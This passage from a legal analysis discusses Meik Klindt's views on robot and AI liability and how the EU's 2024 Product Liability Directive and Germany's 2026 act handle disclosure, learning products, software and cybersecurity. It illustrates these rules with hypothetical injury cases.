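Other lawyers have supported Klindt's objection to the ePerson. A review of Meik Thöne's book on autonomous systems and tort law, *Thöne, Meik, Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung*, likewise holds that an ePerson without assets of its own would be useless as a defendant. The reviewer compares it with the deodand of English common law, a rule under which a thing that had caused harm could be turned into money for the victim. England replaced the rule with strict liability and insurance in the 19th century. Under such a rule, selling a used warehouse robot might not raise enough to cover the auditor's lost earnings.

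A robot's lack of assets does not by itself rule out an ePerson. A new company has no assets either until its owners put some in, and German law requires 25,000 euros of share capital for an ordinary limited company (GmbH). Legislators could likewise require a fund or an insurance policy for every ePerson. But the manufacturer or the operator would have to pay for it, and the law could achieve the same without creating a new legal person by making them directly liable and requiring them to insure. An ePerson could even leave the auditor worse off if it allowed the companies behind the robot to limit their liability to the money in the fund.

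In February 2017, nine months after the interview, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". The Commission never proposed this. In October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality, and recommended strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. This was the closest proposal to the strict rule for animal keepers, but it did not become law either. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes only manufacturers and other companies in the supply chain liable.

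### Rules written by industry

Klindt preferred that industry regulate itself voluntarily until legislators act. In the interview he said that companies were handling many legal problems of robotics by contract, especially those involving trade secrets, cloud computing, joint development and insurance. Because case law takes time to develop, he said, industry could create legal certainty faster by agreeing on its own rules, which might later become the basis of a statute. He pointed to European product safety law as proof that technical standards can work within a legal framework.

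This is sensible for dealings between companies. The robot's manufacturer and the logistics company can agree in advance who pays for which kind of accident, who keeps the records and who insures the risk. But the auditor has not signed their contract, so it cannot take away her claims, and a voluntary code does not give her a claim if the law gives her none. An industry standard for warehouse robots could help her indirectly, because a court might treat a breach of it as a sign of carelessness. It could also hurt her if the companies set the standard low and the court gave it much weight.

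The example of product safety law only partly supports Klindt, because standards in that field fill in requirements that legislators have already set, while he proposed that standards for robots come before legislation.

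## Software, learning products and the new EU liability rules

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed replacing the Product Liability Directive of 1985. Klindt had thought in 2016 that the existing law was adequate for the near future. In December 2022 he reviewed the draft in *Produkthaftungsrichtlinie*, a one-page column for *Betriebs-Berater* (Klindt 2022). He called the old directive known and proven, and wrote that it had lain untouched in the archives for 37 years. The EU had in fact amended it once, in 1999, to include unprocessed farm products. Klindt took most of the proposed changes calmly, except for disclosure of evidence, which he put first.

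He also noted that member states would have only a year to adapt their laws. The draft would have applied twelve months after it entered into force, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022). The European Parliament and Council's final *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gave them about two years, until 9 December 2026.

### Disclosure of evidence

Under Article 4 of the 1985 directive, the injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. The directive has no rules on how to obtain the evidence, so that depends on national procedural law. In Germany, section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO) lets a judge order the production of a document only if one of the parties has referred to it, and an injured person can hardly refer to an internal test report she has never heard of.

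Article 8 of the draft went well beyond this. Once a claimant had presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Klindt compared the proposal to an unexpected blow to the back of the head. He argued that strict liability had justified the claimant's heavy burden of proof, because the manufacturer pays even without fault and in return the claimant has to prove everything else. He said disclosure would upset this "fair balance". He also objected that the procedure came from English and American law and would change the legal culture of product liability disputes.

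The argument holds only if strict liability gave claimants something valuable. It gave them little in the case of learning robots, because a learning robot's defect usually lies in its design or instructions, and Wagner found that strict liability for such defects hardly differs from fault-based liability. Claimants still carry the burden Klindt describes.

Claimants are also less able to carry that burden than they were in 1985. An expert can find the bad weld in a broken ladder, but an injured person cannot see why a learning system acted as it did. The German law professor Wilmer lists the "black box" problem, the lack of predictability and the large number of parties involved among the difficulties of AI liability in the lecture slides *KI und Haftung*. The directive's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, refer to the manufacturer's advantage in obtaining and understanding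 product information.

German law already had some disclosure rules too. Klindt's colleague Arun Kapoor mentions section 33g of the German competition act, which lets victims of cartels demand documents, as a possible model. The Medicines Act similarly entitles patients to information from the maker of a drug that may have harmed them. But these are exceptions, and Kapoor (2025) confirms in *New Product Liability Directive* that German civil procedure had no general duty of disclosure on this scale.

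The adopted rule, now Article 9, keeps the plausibility test and limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. Courts must consider trade secrets and can order measures to keep them confidential. Defendants can also demand evidence from the claimant if they show that they need it for their defence. A claimant needs a pending lawsuit and a plausible case, and the court checks the scope of the request, whereas in American discovery the parties first demand documents from each other directly.

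Article 10 may help claimants more than the documents do. The burden of proof stays with them, but the court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under them she does not have to explain how an AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

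German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so "likely" is a lower standard of proof. Klindt was therefore right that the reform would shift the balance towards claimants. He does not discuss the presumptions in his column, although the draft already contained them.

### Software and design files

The 1985 directive defined products as movable objects and electricity, and lawyers argued for decades over whether software qualified. According to Klindt, nobody disputed that software in physical form, such as a program on a disk, was a product, and the draft of the new directive settled the rest of the dispute by also covering algorithms in the cloud. He called this and the other remaining changes less spectacular but modern enough. Article 4(1) of the adopted directive expressly includes software. The German bill follows it, and BVMed lists cloud software alongside software stored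 on a device. The passage on data carriers in Klindt's commentary has therefore lost much of its importance for liability.

Klindt wrote that the draft also treated CAD programs, which engineers use to design objects, as products. A CAD program is a product because it is software. A separate rule in the adopted text covers the design file if it contains the information a machine needs to make the object. If someone sells a design file for a bicycle pedal that is too thin in one place, and a pedal printed from it snaps, the seller may be liable.

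The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. If a faulty update deletes someone's family photos, the owner may have a claim for the resulting loss. If an AI tax program makes a mistake that costs its user 2,000 euros, the user has no claim under the directive but may have one under the contract with the seller.

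### Products that keep learning

Under the 1985 directive, courts judged a product's safety as of the time the manufacturer put it into circulation, so the manufacturer of the warehouse robot could blame what the robot learned later. The rule suited products like lawnmowers, which the manufacturer no longer controls once they leave the factory.

The draft would have courts also consider a product's ability to learn after the sale when judging whether it is defective. Klindt put "to learn" in quotation marks and added "whatever that is supposed to mean". He guessed that the Commission meant neural networks and self-learning algorithms inside devices. Article 7(2)(c) of the adopted directive refers to the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features", but the directive still does not define learning.

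His guess was slightly too broad. Many neural networks learn only in the factory, so this provision does not apply to them unless they can acquire new features in some other way. But a definition matters less than he suggested, because the court looks at the effect on the product. If a robot moves more dangerously in June than in March, the court can take that into account without deciding whether the change counts as learning.

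The rules on timing probably matter more. Under Article 11(2), the manufacturer can no longer argue that a defect arose after the sale if the cause is software within its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates. A recital makes an exception where the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer has supplied.

Klindt had objected to a similar extension of manufacturers' duties in his February 2022 column against a general right to repair. A narrower version of that right took effect in Germany on 31 July 2026. It covers certain devices, including printers, smartphones and tablets, according to the news report *Recht auf Reparatur tritt in Kraft* (2026).

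### A home robot injures its user

Suppose a woman of 80 buys a robot that helps her out of her armchair. The manufacturer places it on the market in March 2027 and sends software updates every month. The robot adapts the speed of the lift to its user. She often tells it to hurry, so over four months it learns to pull harder. One morning it pulls her up before she has found her footing, and she falls and breaks her hip.

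She sues the manufacturer. She has the hospital report and her grandson's video from the week before, which shows the robot jerking her out of the chair. This is probably enough to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to hand over the records of the lifts, the test reports and similar complaints from other customers. It can require a readable summary instead of millions of sensor readings, and restrict access to the learning method if that is a trade secret.

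If the records show that the lifting speed has doubled since March, an expert can explain why that is dangerous for someone of her age, and she may not need any presumption. If the manufacturer withholds the records, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Her case is harder if the robot never stored any records, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. She would then have to rely on the rule for excessive difficulties and show that a defect was likely, which the video would help her do.

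The manufacturer might reply that the robot was safe in March and only became dangerous through learning. Article 11(2) rules out this defence, since the cause lies in software that the manufacturer can update. The manufacturer could also argue that science could not have detected the defect. The German insurers' association GDV confirms in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the government's bill keeps this second defence. Under the directive, however, the relevant knowledge now includes what became known while the manufacturer still controlled the product. Nurses already know that a frail person can fall if someone pulls her up too fast.

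Finally, the manufacturer would argue that she told the robot to hurry. A court can reduce her compensation if she was at fault, for example by overriding a warning. Impatience alone should not count for much, because the manufacturer could easily have foreseen it and set a maximum speed.

If the manufacturer had placed the same robot on the market in November 2026, the old law would apply. She would have no right to disclosure under the directive and, as in the warehouse case, the two sides would argue about whether the defect existed from the start.

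They would have the same argument under the new law if the robot learned entirely on its own and the manufacturer could not update it. This is awkward because a manufacturer that cannot correct its robots keeps a defence that one with an update service loses. Product safety law will require security updates for most connected products, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Liability for attacks by hackers

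The 1985 directive did not mention cybersecurity. The draft required courts to consider safety requirements, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", and Article 7(2)(f) of the adopted directive uses the same words. Klindt found the rule astonishingly undefined, because it was unclear who would set the requirements. He was also very uneasy with the idea that a product's features should include resistance to deliberate, unlawful attacks by others.

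The EU has since largely answered the first complaint. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for products with digital elements. Most of these requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Machinery Regulation adds requirements for machines from January 2027.

His second complaint concerns fairness, since a manufacturer does not usually pay when a criminal misuses its product. But the manufacturer of a networked robot chooses to connect it to the internet, and can protect it far better than the buyer can. Poor security can also give an intruder access to every robot the manufacturer has sold. If they all leave the factory with the same password, and an intruder uses it to make one of them push its owner down the stairs, it seems reasonable to call the robot defective.

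Manufacturers now take responsibility for intentional damage by hackers, as Kapoor writes, but only if the product lacked the safety that people may expect or the law requires. A break-in alone would not prove a defect, because a skilled attacker may get into even a well-protected robot. But if there is a defect, Article 13(1) prevents the manufacturer from reducing the compensation on the ground that a third party contributed to the damage. It has to pay in full and try to recover the money from the hacker, whom it will probably never find. Klindt's unease is easiest to understand here, though otherwise the loss would fall on the injured person, who is even less likely to find the hacker.

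### Modified products, warehouses and judgments

The 1985 directive had no special rule for people who altered a product after its sale. Klindt knew the problem from machinery law, where, he wrote, authorities could often explain serious accidents only by on-site changes to a machine's safety design. He noted that German courts could already deal with such changes under section 823, but the draft made them a separate ground for liability. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as a manufacturer. Product safety law defines what counts as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a substantial change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also affect the hazard or raise the risk.

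This can relieve the original manufacturer of liability for other people's changes, which may be one reason Klindt did not object. But the manufacturer remains liable for substantial changes it makes or authorises. According to the recitals, even an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a change. The ten-year period after which claims normally expire would then restart.

Repair shops worried that their work could make them manufacturers under the new rules. In January 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, asked for the German act to state that installation, maintenance and repair do not normally make a business a manufacturer. It argued that injured consumers would tend to turn to the local business first.

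Klindt also reported that fulfilment service providers, companies that store, pack or ship goods for others, would become liable. Under the 1985 directive, an injured person could sue the producer, the importer or, if nobody could identify the producer, the supplier. The draft added fulfilment providers as substitute defendants, a role they already had in product safety law. Article 8(1) makes them liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or authorised representative in the EU. If a German warehouse sends out heaters for such a manufacturer and one sets fire to a flat, the tenant can sue the warehouse company.

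Klindt openly welcomed only one change, a public database of judgments, which the 1985 directive did not include. He described the draft as covering national judgments from courts at every level, but Article 19 of the adopted directive requires publication only of final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts. The database will leave out settlements made out of court and cases that end at first instance.

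### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

On the same day as the draft Product Liability Directive, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including claims against companies that only use an AI system. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. Klindt mentioned it as another reason for the alarm over disclosure. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

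In *Wilder Westen nach der Rücknahme der KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, a conference talk by two lawyers in Cologne, Meyer and Krumm (2025) used the example of delivery drones to ask whether the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive had left a "Wild West". The term would be exaggerated for drones, since German aviation law already makes the keeper of an aircraft strictly liable for accidents. The gap is wider where no such law exists and the harm is not physical. If a company's AI system unfairly rejects a job applicant, she has not suffered any kind of damage that the Product Liability Directive covers. She has to rely on national law, such as the rules against discrimination, without the disclosure and presumptions that the withdrawn directive would have added.

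### The German act of 2026

The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the new ProdHaftG for 8 October 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the act that week. It applies from 9 December 2026 and is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989 (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The EU had to correct the directive in May 2026 because neither the new directive nor the old one covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The original wording of the new directive covered only products placed on the market after that date, while the old directive covered those placed before it.

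Business associations repeated Klindt's objection during the legislative process. In its statement *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) said the disclosure rules contradicted fundamental principles of German civil procedure. It warned that companies would have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions, and called for safeguards for trade secrets. The industry federation BDI complained in the Bundestag's lobby register (Lobbyregister, 2026) that the reform tilted a balanced system against industry and risked abusive lawsuits, and it asked for a restrictive interpretation.

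German courts have little room for that. Article 3 of the directive forbids member states to give injured people more or less protection than it provides, except where it expressly allows them to. The Viennese law professor Christiane Wendehorst had told the Bundestag's legal affairs committee that the bill aimed to adopt the directive one to one but changed its wording and structure considerably (Wendehorst (2026), *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Lawyers may look for arguments in those changes, but if the German wording is ambiguous, courts have to follow the directive as far as they can.

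The BDI also objected to removing the limits on liability. The 1989 act caps a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect at 85 million euros and makes owners bear the first 500 euros of property damage. The directive allows neither. The cap rarely mattered for ordinary goods, but it could matter more for robots, because one faulty update can reach a whole fleet at once.

### Klindt's work on AI since 2023

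Since his July 2023 seminar on the EU's draft digital rules, Klindt's documented work on AI has mainly been teaching and speaking. Noerr describes his publications as books and articles on product safety law, recalls, cost claims, product liability, and health, safety and the environment. Kapoor, not Klindt, wrote the firm's January 2025 article on the final Product Liability Directive. Kapoor called strict liability "a sharp sword" and predicted that the directive's definitions would leave considerable room for interpretation.

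Klindt is due to chair the Vienna workshop on military AI in February 2027. According to the programme in Lexxion's *Responsible Defence AI*, he will open with a talk on the European rules that affect defence AI and close with a session on the future of responsible defence AI. Other speakers will cover export controls, public procurement, battlefield targeting and human control over weapons.
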